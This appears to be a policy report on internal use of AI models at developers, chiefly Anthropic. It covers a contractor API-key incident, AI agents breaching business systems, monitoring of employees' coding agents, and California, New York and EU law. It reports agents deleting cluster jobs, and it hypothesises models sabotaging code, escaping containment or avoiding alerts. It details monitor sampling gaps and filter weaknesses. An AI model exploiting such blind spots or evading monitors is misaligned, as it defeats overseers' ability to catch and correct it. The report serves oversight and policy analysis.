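Anthropic describes these defences mainly as protection for weights and other privileged resources. For example, only approved devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and the hourly rule applies to privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic doesn't say that employees must pass the same checks to use an internal model. If an internal chat tool with lighter filters needs only an ordinary login, the model's answers are less protected than its weights.

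A colleague could approve an employee's access to a helpful-only model once per project, since approving every chat would be impractical.

### Contractors get a key to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key. They had used the key to access models outside their assigned work.

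According to The Next Web, the access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the contractors could reach Mythos Preview, which ran without the biology classifiers.

Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks. According to ai.rud.is, the access ran through the vendor's environment, not the service Anthropic's customers use.

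The ninety-minute response was fast, but the contractors had already had access to Mythos Preview for nearly two weeks. Even an instant response would have shortened their access by less than half a percent. Earlier detection would have helped far more, but the alarm came from someone outside the company.

Biology classifiers probably didn't screen requests made with the key, because Anthropic had left them off on these platforms since May 2025. The contractors may therefore have had lighter filters before the theft, which gave them better models to use without the classifiers. They would still have faced Mythos Preview's refusal training. Two weeks is at the short end of the "weeks or months" that Anthropic thinks a novice would need to get close to a weapon. But the whole route was open for more than two weeks, and someone with more expertise might need less time.

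Press reports from that month describe what was probably the same incident. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's source said the group had used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

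The two accounts match on the month, the model and the route, but The Next Web doesn't connect them. If they describe the same incident, people other than the contractors may have used the key. A developer can cancel a stolen key for everyone at once, but until it does, the key works for anyone who has a copy and can reach the system that accepts it.

*How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (Tom's Hardware) traces the forum group's access to an earlier data breach at Mercor, a vendor that handles data for several AI companies. Attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including personal information about Mercor's job candidates. The article attributes the Mercor breach to one at LiteLLM, a software supplier.

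This could be consistent with Anthropic's account, because information from a breach could have helped someone find or exploit the flaw in the platform. The problem is probably not unique to Anthropic, since developers that use the same vendor are exposed to its weaknesses however carefully they vet their own staff. Tom's Hardware reported that some of Mercor's clients were reconsidering their contracts. But the breach at Mercor isn't evidence that anyone gained unauthorised use of another developer's models.

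### Cathedral's agents enter Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, outsiders got into Anthropic without going through its models. Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup, said its AI agents had exploited weaknesses in business software that Anthropic used (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Cathedral's founders are former members of DOGE, a US government cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk.

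Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), drawing on the Washington Post, reports that the agents got in through outside companies' administration and sales software after running for less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said that Cathedral had reached a limited set of information related to IT, sales and human resources, but not model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked the access the same day. It said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the weaknesses.

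The two companies also disagreed about whether Cathedral had behaved properly. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports both sides. Anthropic said that some customer contact and account details had been exposed and that Cathedral had broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

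Cathedral works in security and Anthropic has customers to reassure, so both companies have an interest in how the story is told. But they agree on the main point, that AI agents got into some of Anthropic's internal systems.

The intrusion is weak evidence about the safety of Anthropic's models. The agents didn't reach the weights, which fits with Anthropic's practice of separating more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones. But Anthropic blocked the agents after a short time, so this doesn't show how well that separation would hold against someone who went unnoticed for a month. Anthropic's assurance about weights, source code and customers' conversations also doesn't cover whether an intruder could have used an internal model.

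Access to the business systems could still help an intruder use a model. Private messages and meeting transcripts may reveal who works on what, which would make it easier to impersonate an employee when asking a colleague for approval. At Anthropic, some agents read the internal chat, so an intruder who could post there might be able to influence them without stealing anyone's login. Neither company is reported to have said that Cathedral could post messages.

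Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to company systems was already an enormous problem for everyone. Anthropic's advice to the industry covers part of this problem by suggesting central control of third-party applications as one precaution against theft of model weights.

### Which attackers does ASL-3 leave out?

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to protect weights from criminal groups, terrorists, hacktivists and corporate spies. It also covers "basic insiders", who have no access to the systems that process weights and can't request it. In its 2025 and February 2026 reports, Anthropic excludes:

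- state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new methods of attack or by compromising an insider;
- about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's that can exploit previously unknown software flaws;
- sophisticated insiders, who have or can request access to the weight systems.

Anthropic has widened its exclusion of insiders over time. According to its policy page, before May 2025 it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. The August 2026 risk report still excluded sophisticated insiders, as well as states using new attack chains, according to ai.rud.is.

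Anthropic's stated reason for not protecting against these insiders has changed more than the exclusion itself. In 2025 it argued that its models were not dangerous enough to warrant such protection. In February 2026 it said that defending against these insiders and against nation-states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". By August it said that no frontier developer could do so.

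The exclusion may now cover misuse as well as theft. The 2025 list appeared only in the rules on protecting weights, but an appendix to the February report also applies a similar list to ASL-3's protections against persistent misuse. Read literally, the appendix says those protections are not meant to withstand an employee with access to the weight systems. Anthropic doesn't discuss the change, so this could be loose drafting in a short summary.

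Stolen accounts make these categories of attacker less useful. ASL-3 covers criminal groups, but a group that takes over the laptop of an engineer who can request access to weights gains much of the access a sophisticated insider would have. Anthropic tries to prevent such takeovers and lists compromised employee devices among six main routes of attack. If a takeover succeeds, the group faces defences that Anthropic says are not designed to stop a sophisticated insider.

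Anthropic has since reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights. A thief with stolen credentials therefore gets less access immediately and is more likely to need approval. The change doesn't necessarily shrink the excluded group, because Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider includes employees who can request temporary access.

The pressure on these defences is likely to grow. Anthropic wrote in August that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its exposure had been growing faster than its defences. Anthropic also expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes other ways to use its models without safeguards, partly by verifying customers more strictly, according to ai.rud.is. Stolen staff accounts should become more attractive too, as they could let attackers get unfiltered answers without moving terabytes of data.

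### How much of the trust in staff survives?

A developer trusts its employees because it chose them carefully, knows who they are and can dismiss them. If someone steals an employee's account, the developer knows whose account it is but not who is using it. Its hiring checks didn't cover the thief, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter them.

The employee's good character still helps a little. A conscientious researcher is more likely to report a lost device or a strange login, and an honest colleague may refuse an odd request for approval. But both have to notice something wrong first, and in the April case the warning came from outside.

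Unusual questions may also expose a thief, though this is least likely for the accounts with the most valuable exemptions. Questions about viruses would look strange coming from a payroll engineer's account but routine coming from a virologist's.

Limits on the account itself protect best against stolen credentials, because they apply to whoever is using the account. They include restricting a filter exemption to one subject, accepting requests only from certain machines, and ending access automatically. A developer can reasonably lift filters for a named researcher who works under such limits, but not for everyone who can log in.

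Time limits on access could alone greatly reduce the risk from stolen credentials. Suppose a researcher needs a helpful-only model for one 30-day project a year, and a thief controls the researcher's account for 14 days at a random time.

- With a permanent exemption, the thief can always use the model.
- With an exemption only during the project, the thief's 14 days overlap with it about (30 + 14) ÷ 365 = 12% of the time.

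The time limit prevents about seven in eight of these thefts from opening the unrestricted model, and it requires the researcher to make one access request a year. It helps less if the thief can time the theft or request a new exemption in the researcher's name. A second person's approval is most useful against such a request, provided that the colleague checks with the researcher in person or by phone, not through the account that made it.

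## Who records what staff and their agents do, and does anyone look?

A thief using a stolen account, a reckless agent or a dishonest employee may make odd requests. The company can use these as warnings only if it logs them, scans the log for signs of trouble, has a person read what the scan finds, and holds someone to account.

AI developers have failed at each of these steps. Anthropic kept no log for the employee whose agents deleted jobs on its cluster. On its contractor platforms, it kept conversations but no record of what the classifiers flagged. At OpenAI, staff looked into an alert two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and let the test continue. So a company that says it "monitors internal use" may be taking all four steps or only one.

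### Anthropic's 2023 plan to log everything

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned to log all internal use of any model that reached ASL-3. It would keep inputs and outputs, including those from testing and training, for at least 30 days, and check the logs for harmful use and for unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world. Its automatic misuse detection would cover its own staff as well as customers.

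Anthropic never had to carry out this 2023 plan, because it rewrote the policy before it had an ASL-3 model. The later version required only "a combination of access controls and monitoring" for internal use. The 2023 plan is still a useful benchmark because it was Anthropic's own view of what a dangerous model would need.

Keeping transcripts for 30 days now looks short, because Anthropic took months to notice some of its models' break-ins during hacking tests. If it had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have had no transcripts of those break-ins to search when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

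### Why monitor people you trust?

Steven Adler (2025), who used to work at OpenAI, argued that AI companies should monitor all internal use of their most capable models, even if they fully trust their employees. In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, he worried that companies weren't monitoring most of this use, even though staff relied on the models to write security code and analyse safety tests. He advised outsiders to assume that a company can't see everything its models are doing internally unless the company specifically says it can.

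Adler thinks an AI model used only inside a company could endanger people outside it, even if everyone on staff is honest. A model that helps write the code meant to contain it could weaken that code and escape, and the damage might then be impossible to undo. Adler compares this to a pathogen leaking from a laboratory. A carmaker's faulty prototype is less of a threat to the public, because the company can drive it around its own campus without endangering pedestrians elsewhere.

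At a minimum, Adler wants companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of problems such as scheming, and follow up on anything worrying. As models improve, he expects companies to need real-time controls for the most urgent cases.

The minimum version is cheap and hard to object to, but it works only after an agent has acted. It can help a company find a weakness that an agent planted in its code last week, before anyone exploits it, but it can't restore deleted files or retrieve data that an agent has already sent out.

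### What Anthropic checked in February 2026

Ten months later, Anthropic published figures on how it monitored its employees' use of Claude Code. A supervising model, Claude Opus 4.5, looked for misaligned actions after they happened. For more than 90% of employees, it checked at least 10% of code edits and commands.

The system worked in stages each week:

1. The supervisor raised about 10,000 alerts.
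2. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common kinds of false alarm.
3. Another tool based on Sonnet 4.5 summarised the transcripts that were left.
4. A researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 transcripts.

The 10% figure understates how much the supervisor saw, because each time it checked an action it also read everything the agent had done earlier in the session. If each action has an independent 10% chance of being checked, and an agent deletes a folder it shouldn't and then takes 20 more actions, the supervisor has 21 chances to see the deletion.

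- Chance that it misses all 21: 0.9^21 = 0.11
- Chance that it sees the deletion at least once: 1 − 0.11 = 0.89, or 89%

The result depends heavily on when in the session the agent does the harm.

| Actions after the harmful one | Chance that the supervisor sees it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Checking is weakest at the end of a session, which matters because a harmful action may itself end the session, for example by crashing the machine or prompting the user to stop the agent. Anthropic also doesn't say how it chose which actions to check. If it picked whole sessions at random instead of single actions, the chance of a session being checked would be 10% however long it lasted.

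These odds apply only to employees the monitor covered. They are also only the odds that the supervisor reads about the deletion, and it must still recognise the deletion as harmful.

### Did the supervisor recognise harm when it saw it?

Anthropic tested this in what it calls an early pilot evaluation. It measured recall, the share of harmful sessions that the supervisor flagged.

| Test sessions | Number | Flagged |
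|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sessions with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks supplied by AISI | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by scholars working with Apollo Research | 46 | 98% |
| Real sessions that researchers had edited by hand | 5 | 100% |

The edited real sessions are the most realistic, but there are only five, so a supervisor that catches just 55% of such sessions would still catch all five about one time in 20. Anthropic used much older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to help produce at least two of the larger sets, and a newer model might hide its actions better.

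If the supervisor checks 89% of harmful actions and recognises 91% of those, it flags about 81% of all harmful actions. That would be a good result for a system that checks one action in ten, but its alerts still have to reach a person.

### From 10,000 alerts to 20 transcripts

People can't read every alert. At ten minutes each, 10,000 alerts a week would take 1,667 hours, the full working time of about 42 people. Reading 20 transcripts takes one person a little over three hours. The filter between the supervisor and the researcher therefore determines most of what anyone sees. As of February, Anthropic had tested the supervisor but not the filter.

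By August it had results for both stages. According to Mowshowitz, the first stage did very well. The second cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discarded many real problems, and in two cases it lost most of them.

Mowshowitz thinks this is probably fine if the filter loses real problems more or less at random. For example, if it lets through 40% of real alerts and an agent triggers one in each of five sessions by doing the same harmful thing, the chance that at least one alert gets through is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%. But if the filter always mistakes that behaviour for a false alarm, it will discard every alert, however many times the agent repeats the behaviour.

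Staff then have to decide what to do about the problems that get through. Anthropic wrote in February that it was more likely to set up a well-staffed team for a major problem, such as models cheating in training, and less likely to investigate rarer failures with no clear path to catastrophe. It hadn't tested how well its investigations worked. It expected them to catch blatant misalignment but said they might miss subtler cases without a "smoking gun".

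Anthropic hopes that even an inconclusive investigation could lead to better training. Mowshowitz warns that a developer that uses monitoring results to shape training may teach its models to hide bad behaviour from the monitor. Repairing a training task that rewarded cheating is fairly safe, but penalising a model whenever it sets off an alert is much more likely to teach it to avoid alerts. Anthropic seems aware of the difference. When it added a new classifier to its training tasks this summer, it modified the classifier so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

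### Coverage in August 2026

By August, Anthropic was running two monitors on most employees' use. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, read only the model's output, including its reasoning. The other, based on Claude Opus 4.8, also read the prompt, which for an agent normally includes the earlier part of the session. ai.rud.is lists how much traffic each checked.

| What the monitor read | Internal traffic | Share checked |
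|---|---|---|
| Output only | Outputs with reasoning from common agent tools | All |
| Output only | Other outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Prompt and output | Possibly impactful actions from common coding tools | 25% |
| Prompt and output | Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Prompt and output | Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The fuller monitor also checked everything that the output-only monitor flagged. Researchers now read about 50 transcripts a week, up from 20.

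This is strong coverage for ordinary coding. If an agent does something harmful and then takes 20 more possibly impactful actions, the fuller monitor has a 99.8% chance of reading about it, assuming again that it picks actions independently. In the 0.2% group, the chance after 20 more calls is about 4%, and it would take roughly 350 calls to reach 50%.

Anthropic had put most of its monitoring on its employees' everyday coding tools. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened elsewhere, in the 0.2% group.

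Anthropic also acknowledges that a model that understood its situation well enough could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. It asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and neither named these. That is mildly reassuring, although a model planning to use a weakness would have reason not to mention it.

The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring in the spring found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Anthropic said none was as severe as the weaknesses it already knew about. Mowshowitz at first found this comforting and then changed his mind, presumably because it means that Anthropic's monitoring already had worse ones.

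Mowshowitz also objects that the system skips steps in which a model uses no tools. A model could use such steps to plan something or to talk its user into a bad decision. He would give every output at least a small random chance of being checked, however harmless it looked. Anthropic's random sample comes close to this, but it covers only 0.02% of exchanges, and not consistently.

### "Eyes on everything"

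Anthropic has a more ambitious goal, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. Once AI can automate its research, the company plans to log all critical development work and search it for worrying behaviour, security threats, and training data or methods that conflict with Claude's constitution.

In some ways the new goal goes further than the 2023 plan, which dealt with the models' inputs and outputs. A log of all critical development work would also include what people do without a model, such as changing a training script by hand. But the goal is also narrower in one way, because not all internal use is critical development work. An employee who asks a chat tool about viruses isn't developing AI, so the new goal might not cover that conversation, although the 2023 plan would have.

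Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic is not close to meeting this goal and the others it has set for the same threshold, and that meeting all of them still wouldn't be enough.

Anthropic gave no new sampling rates when it announced wider after-the-fact monitoring at the end of August. Traffic that a monitor checks 0.2% of the time could count as covered, so outsiders can't tell how much more likely any given interaction is to be checked. Anthropic also admitted that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only run automatic reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

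### What is known about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta?

OpenAI monitors most of its employees' coding agents. Its 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert covers what people must do after reading an alert, which Anthropic's figures give little information about.

METR learned how Google, Meta and the other companies in its pilot monitored internal use, but its public summary gives no figures for any of them, so the public knows less than METR about whether Google DeepMind and Meta check their employees' agents.

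Most of the known gaps in internal monitoring are Anthropic's. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic monitors less than its competitors, since publishing sampling rates opens a company to criticism. Other developers' survey answers contain no rates to check, though some of these developers reported logging all internal use.

### Whose privacy do the opt-outs protect?

In February a "fairly small minority" of Anthropic's employees had opted out of the supervisor. The only reason Anthropic gives is that some of them used Claude Code with user data, which needed privacy protections that the supervisor couldn't yet provide.

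It also creates a gap where an agent that handles customers' data could do a lot of damage by leaking it. A monitor could instead run inside the system that holds the data and send out only a short alert, so nobody outside the team reads the transcript.

Anthropic is already trying something similar with customers. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic flags possible misuse, while the customer keeps the prompts and responses in its own cloud storage and investigates the alerts itself. The same arrangement might suit an Anthropic team that works with user data, although the team would then be investigating itself unless someone from another department could open the files.

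Monitoring also affects employees' privacy, since someone might ask a work chatbot about an illness or a dispute with their manager. In August Anthropic excluded some non-coding use from its after-the-fact monitoring but still logged most of it. This is a reasonable compromise because the company can review a logged conversation if it has cause to, without routinely scanning everyone's personal questions. A company that does this should also record who opens the logs and why.

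The exclusion leaves misuse to other systems, but the monitors were never designed to catch much of it. They flag an agent that deceives its user, departs seriously from what the user wanted, sabotages its task, weakens security, or tries to avoid being watched. They may flag nothing when a model does exactly what its user asked, as in Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials.

Anthropic's security team does most of the monitoring of employees. It tracks activity on the company's servers and devices, mainly to catch outside attackers and malicious insiders. This monitoring might detect an employee copying thousands of files but seems less likely to detect one who asks a model 40 questions about pathogens, so gaps in the separate misuse classifiers matter.

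### Who checks the senior staff?

The 2023 policy gave one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making sure Anthropic kept its commitments. The officer would report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter and point out any deficiencies.

These reports and the anonymous channel for staff help the board hold the company to its policy, but they don't establish who reviews a senior person's own use of the models. Suppose a head of research, to meet a deadline, tells a team to run its agents with the monitor off, and a researcher who reviews transcripts notices the instruction. If the head of research manages that researcher, raising the matter could hurt the researcher's career, and the head of research would be responsible for acting on a complaint about their own conduct.

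A company could deal with this by sending alerts about senior staff directly to the board or an outside body, and by preventing anyone from deleting or editing the logs of their own work. No developer is known to have publicly described such a route for alerts. Anthropic's recommendation that controls should bind even the chief executive applies only once AI can automate research. Its coverage figures don't separate out senior staff, so they can't show whether any executives opted out.

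Punishing employees whenever their agents misbehaved would give them a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic learns about odd behaviour partly because employees report it, through a feedback button or on internal chat, and they do this most in the first days of using a new model. In the case of the deleted jobs, other people contributed besides the employee who set the task. Someone had left outdated instructions in place, and nobody had made sure that logging was on.

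### Customers' agents may get less scrutiny

Anthropic monitors its employees' agents for sabotage more closely than its customers' agents. In February it said that for outside use it relied on feedback buttons, emails, social media posts and the many outside researchers who study its models. It expected the people affected to report a significant fraction of highly consequential incidents.

That is plausible when an agent wipes a database, because the owner will complain. It is much less plausible for sabotage, because a customer may not notice that an agent has quietly weakened their code. Anthropic expected Claude Opus 4.6's users to include major governments and other frontier AI developers, where hidden sabotage could do as much harm as it would at Anthropic.

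There are good reasons for the difference. Employees' agents can reach Anthropic's own training code, and a company has more right to read its staff's work than its customers' files. Anthropic also has no transcripts to scan later for customers whose data it doesn't keep. The trial that Abdullahi describes alerts customers to possible misuse, which is a different problem from a model sabotaging its user's work. Customers who wanted their agents checked for sabotage as thoroughly as Anthropic checks its employees' coding agents would probably have to build the monitor themselves.

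## Does any law require the same safeguards for staff?

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires an AI developer to apply the same filters to its staff as to the public. All three have rules that cover internal use, but these mainly require developers to plan for the risks and report on them. A developer can therefore comply while its employees use a helpful-only model.

Suppose a developer makes a helpful-only model by giving one of its existing models some extra training. It lets 200 employees use the model for six months and never releases it. The developer earns $10 billion a year, has offices in California and New York, and has customers in Europe. The law in each place determines what the developer would have to write down and for whom.

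### California makes developers follow their own plans

SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Goodwin. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

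The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts extra training towards that total, so a developer can't make a large model exempt by turning it into a helpful-only one. But the law doesn't cover a model below the threshold, however dangerous it is.

The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Employees are not third parties, so the developer in the example doesn't have to publish the transparency report that a release would require. Giving the model to contractors who rate its answers probably wouldn't require a report either, because the definition excludes access given to third parties mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

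The law requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so the developer might argue that 200 users are too few, but the requirement to describe how it manages catastrophic risk has no such threshold.

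"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. A helpful-only model that knows a lot about viruses could pose such a risk, but the harm from an agent that deletes a colleague's jobs is far below the threshold.

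The developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones. If a manager gives a helpful-only model to 200 people without approval, the developer has broken the law when its framework reserves those models for approved researchers, but not when it lets managers hand them out freely. The developer can also change a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

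The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, so six months of use would normally mean two. The law doesn't list what a summary must contain, so a summary might not mention the 200 users or the missing refusals. The public can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

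Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" and must say whether it involved internal use. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A filter being off for eleven months with no known harm, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms, probably wouldn't count.

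### New York adds registration and faster reports

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) repeats California's definitions of "deploy" and "catastrophic risk" and its two clauses on internal use. It differs in several ways that would affect the example:

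- The framework has to describe the developer's approach "in detail".
- The summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule other than every three months.
- The developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.
- A first violation can cost $1 million, and each later one $3 million.
- The developer can't develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years.

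The disclosure statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models. New York would know that the developer exists without learning from the statement that it has a helpful-only model. The office can write further reporting rules, so it could ask for more information later.

New York's office may also pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Kwon and Casper treat California as similar on this point, but its sharing clause mentions only incident reports and reports from employees.

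The original New York bill was stricter than the amended version. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including harm from the developer's own use of a model. The amended text has no such ban. The amendment also reduced the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

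### Does the EU's AI Act cover a model that stays inside the company?

The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It is debatable whether these rules cover a model that only staff use, and Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides.

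The Act covers developers that place a general-purpose model on the market. Its coverage of AI systems, which are models built into working software, is broader and includes systems that a developer puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper point to Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They think this would cover most models that staff use for real work, since such models need tools and connections to company software.

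However, the Act excludes models and systems made solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or goes into service. A developer could say that its 200 employees were doing this kind of work. Kwon and Casper reply that the research exemption is for science, such as studies of how models work, and shouldn't cover the use of AI to speed up the development of a commercial product.

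The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a narrower test, under which internal use counts if the process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. The argument that the Act covers the model would therefore be stronger if the 200 employees used it to build a product for European customers than if they used it in an experiment that led to no product. Where they work may matter too, because some arguments for coverage depend on use inside the EU.

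### The EU code requires acceptable risk, not equal filters

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, covers the most capable models. It defines "use" as use by the signatory or anyone else, so it includes use by staff.

A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This duty is stronger than either state's, because the developer must judge the risk and not merely describe its approach. But the developer also writes the criteria for acceptable risk.

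The code requires "appropriate" safeguards that take into account "the model's release and distribution strategy". A developer can therefore justify fewer filters for 200 known employees than for millions of strangers. The code lists filters, refusal training and limiting access to vetted users only as examples of safeguards.

The code calls for some staff to have fewer safeguards. Teams that test a model's dangerous capabilities must have adequate access to it, including a helpful-only version where appropriate. Some outside testers should get one too. A law requiring identical filters for everyone would conflict with this part of the code.

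The code also deals with insiders, but mainly to protect model weights. Signatories must run background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights of an unreleased model or the systems that control access to them. It is unclear whether this includes people who can only chat with the model. Another clause allows "interface-access" to the weights only for people who require it, with a review at least every six months. The wording leaves unclear whether chatting through an internal tool counts as interface access. If it does, the developer would have to authorise each of the 200 employees, which would be close to the test of individual need that outside customers face.

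A signatory must give its full framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of approving it. It must also provide a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must describe the versions the company sells or uses, "including differences in systemic risk mitigations". This comes closest to requiring the comparison critics want between safeguards for staff and those for the public.

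In the example, this matters most if the developer sells the ordinary version of the same model in Europe, because the Model Report for that version should mention the helpful-only one. If the developer sells no version, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly the framework, which is only a high-level description. But their own reading of Recital 97 might imply otherwise, since a model that counts as placed on the market should arguably have a Model Report too.

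### What the developer would have to write down

The table assumes that the laws cover the developer and its model, and that the developer has signed the EU code and reports to each state every three months.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models |
| **For the public** | Framework that covers internal use | Framework that covers internal use in detail | Summary of the framework, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
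| **For the regulator** | Two summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Two summaries, plus the disclosure statement | Full framework; also a Model Report if a version is on the market |
| **Missing safeguards** | No express duty to list them | No express duty to list them | Model Report must describe differences between versions |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

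Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would be about $300 million. California's maximum would be 0.01% of that revenue, so it is unlikely to deter the company by itself.

The developer would not have to tell the public in any of the three places that 200 employees have a model without refusals. The AI Office would get the most specific account, but only if the Act applies and the developer has to file a Model Report.

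### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in these laws. The first is unclear scope, as in the word "extensively" and the EU's exemption for research. A model that helps build its successor is both doing useful work and part of a research project, so its developer can often choose the description that suits the company.

The second weakness is that developers assess models at particular moments, while internal models keep changing. Suppose the developer assesses its helpful-only model in January, when the 200 employees can only chat with it. In February it connects the model to the company's code, and in March it lets the model start other agents. The developer decides whether each change is large enough to require a new assessment, and might decide that neither is. The next quarterly summary to the state could mention the changes but wouldn't have to include any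 test results.

The EU code does better here because it lists access to additional tools as a possible reason to update a Model Report. But the duty applies only when the developer has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety is materially weaker, and the developer again judges this itself.

The third weakness is that regulators lack information. When a company releases a model, users and researchers find problems that the company hasn't disclosed. Regulators get little evidence of this kind about a model used only inside the company. They may need information to show that a law applies, but they have no power to demand it until they have shown that the law does apply. Registration in New York helps them find the companies but not the models.

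The contractor case suggests that this third weakness is the most serious. Anthropic didn't know the filter was off, so a regulator relying on its summaries wouldn't have known either, even if every summary was honest. An inspector who could send test questions through each internal tool would have been much more likely to notice.

### What a fuller report would contain

Delaney and colleagues wrote their reporting template in April 2026 to suit all three sets of rules. They point out that the two state laws set no minimum standard for a developer's plan, and they try to supply one, though no developer has to use it.

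Under their template, a developer reports on any internal system that is riskier than everything it has released. A system can qualify because it is more capable, because it has fewer safeguards, or because its training makes misalignment harder to rule out. They list helpful-only models among the systems with fewer safeguards, so the model in the example would qualify whether or not 200 users count as "extensive" use.

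The developer then has to argue that the model is safe enough to use internally, with evidence on means, motive and opportunity:

| | If an employee misuses the model | If the model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | How much more it helps with weapons or hacking than public models do | Its skill at research, hacking and hiding its reasoning |
| **Motive** | How the company vets the 200 employees, and any past security violations | Tests that tempt it to misbehave, and records of past misbehaviour |
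| **Opportunity** | How many people have each level of access, and what the company logs | What it can reach, and whether monitors catch simulated attacks |

A regulator reading such a report would learn about the 200 users and how the company controls them. The public would learn less, because the material on employees belongs in a confidential annex. The report must also include the strongest arguments against its conclusion and an explanation of any evidence it leaves out.

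Delaney and colleagues expect some of these arguments to last longer than others. The argument that a model is too weak to do harm will fail as models improve. Arguments based on access controls and monitoring are strongest when people regularly try to break those controls. They think that in the long run, safety will depend most on whether the model is inclined to cause harm.

If a change undermines the developer's argument, the developer has 14 days to send an update. Otherwise it reports every three months. These requirements are stricter than those in either state law, but the developer still decides when its argument has failed, so the second gap that Kwon and Casper describe remains partly open.

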